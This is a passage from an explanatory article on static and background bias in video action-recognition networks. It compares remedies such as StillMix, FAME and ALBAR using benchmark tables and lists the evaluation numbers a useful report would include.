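A still of a swimmer might then appear faintly over a video of someone riding a horse, with the label "riding a horse". Since the still could come from any activity, training makes the network rely less on static content anywhere in the frame. The developer doesn't have to list the cues or cut anything out.

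The table shows results for one network, Swin-T, on HMDB51. ActorCutMix and FAME are earlier remedies that keep the people or moving regions and replace the background. The last row is from *ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025), which used the same test.

| Remedy | Ordinary videos | Pasted, moving | Pasted, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.92% | 43.93% | 20.46% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.05% | 46.79% | 22.07% |
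| FAME | 73.79% | 51.40% | 26.92% |
| StillMix | 74.82% | 51.81% | 13.39% |
| ALBAR | 72.81% | 53.53% | 1.50% |

FAME and StillMix score almost the same on the moving videos. On the frozen ones, FAME raised accuracy by 6 points and StillMix lowered it by 7, so part of FAME's gain probably comes from relying more on how people look. Ordinary accuracy would not have shown this, because all five figures are within about 2 points of each other.

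Some static cues on a person are good evidence of the activity, such as a fully drawn bow for archery. People can name many activities from a photograph. A low score on frozen videos is desirable only if the developer wants a classifier that depends on movement.

A very low score can also be misleading. ALBAR trains directly on frozen clips, and one of its losses penalises the network for naming the right activity when nothing moves. When Fioresi and colleagues added only that loss, accuracy on the frozen test videos fell to 0%, although guessing among 51 labels would give about 2%. The network had learned the static cues and used them to rule out the right answer. Its accuracy on the moving videos was slightly lower than with no remedy. Fioresi and colleagues fixed this by adding a loss that rewards equal probabilities for every label on frozen clips, and another that makes training more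 stable.

Fioresi and colleagues also found a fault in the pasted videos made from UCF101. Each person was pasted with a rectangular box of the original background, so a skier on a striped background still had snow around them. They made the videos again with tight outlines. On the old videos, Swin-T scored 42.31% without a remedy and 58.22% with StillMix, a gain of about 16 points. On the new ones, it scored 18.78% and 24.68%, a gain of about 6. The tighter outlines may also have removed useful objects such as ski poles, and the networks come from separate training runs. Even so, the measured benefit of a remedy evidently depends a good deal on how the tester cuts out the people.

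### What to report

A remedy can lower one number while a related one gets worse, so a developer should publish several numbers from before and after. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, come close to a model of how to do it. They trained one network on videos with shuffled or repeated frames, so that it would learn static cues, and trained a second to have features statistically independent of the first one's. They also added a scene loss like that of Choi and colleagues. They tested the second network on UCF101 and on Temporal32, the 32 Kinetics activities that people have trouble recognising when the frames are out of order. These are the results of one version of the remedy, with background-only accuracy worked out from the ratio:

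| | UCF101 before | UCF101 after | Temporal32 before | Temporal32 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 91.8% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| Background-only accuracy | 63.5% | 56.9% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| Background-Only Ratio | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Swaps: person's activity | 19.6% | 26.7% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Swaps: background's activity | 32.7% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 27.5% |

On UCF101, the remedy appears to improve these measures with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On Temporal32, it improved the same measures but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. The untreated network could identify 62% of Temporal32's activities with nobody in the video, even though these activities supposedly depend on movement. It had learned to use background cues that people apparently don't use, and it lost accuracy when the remedy trained it to rely on them less.

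A useful report on a remedy would include:

- **Ordinary accuracy**, on every dataset tested. A developer who had tried this remedy only on UCF101 would have thought it almost free.
- **Background-only accuracy as well as the ratio.** On Temporal32, the ratio fell by 0.06 while the accuracy behind it fell by 13 points, because ordinary accuracy fell too. If the remedy trained on masked people, the test should remove them in some other way.
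- **Both conflict measures**, with a note of what each percentage is out of. Kobayashi and colleagues describe background error in words that could mean a share of all swapped videos or only of those the network got wrong.
- **Results by class.** Wang and colleagues plotted every verb's score before their remedy against its score afterwards, which would reveal a class that had paid for the others. Where a class has only 50 test videos, the developer should repeat the training a few times before believing a change of several points.
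- **A test on a cue that the remedy did not target.** After a remedy for backgrounds, this could be the frozen videos, or real clips of people in the wrong clothes for what they are doing. For a vision-language model, it could be an unexpected action in full view, where MASH-VLM did worse than some older models despite its much better scores on empty scenes.
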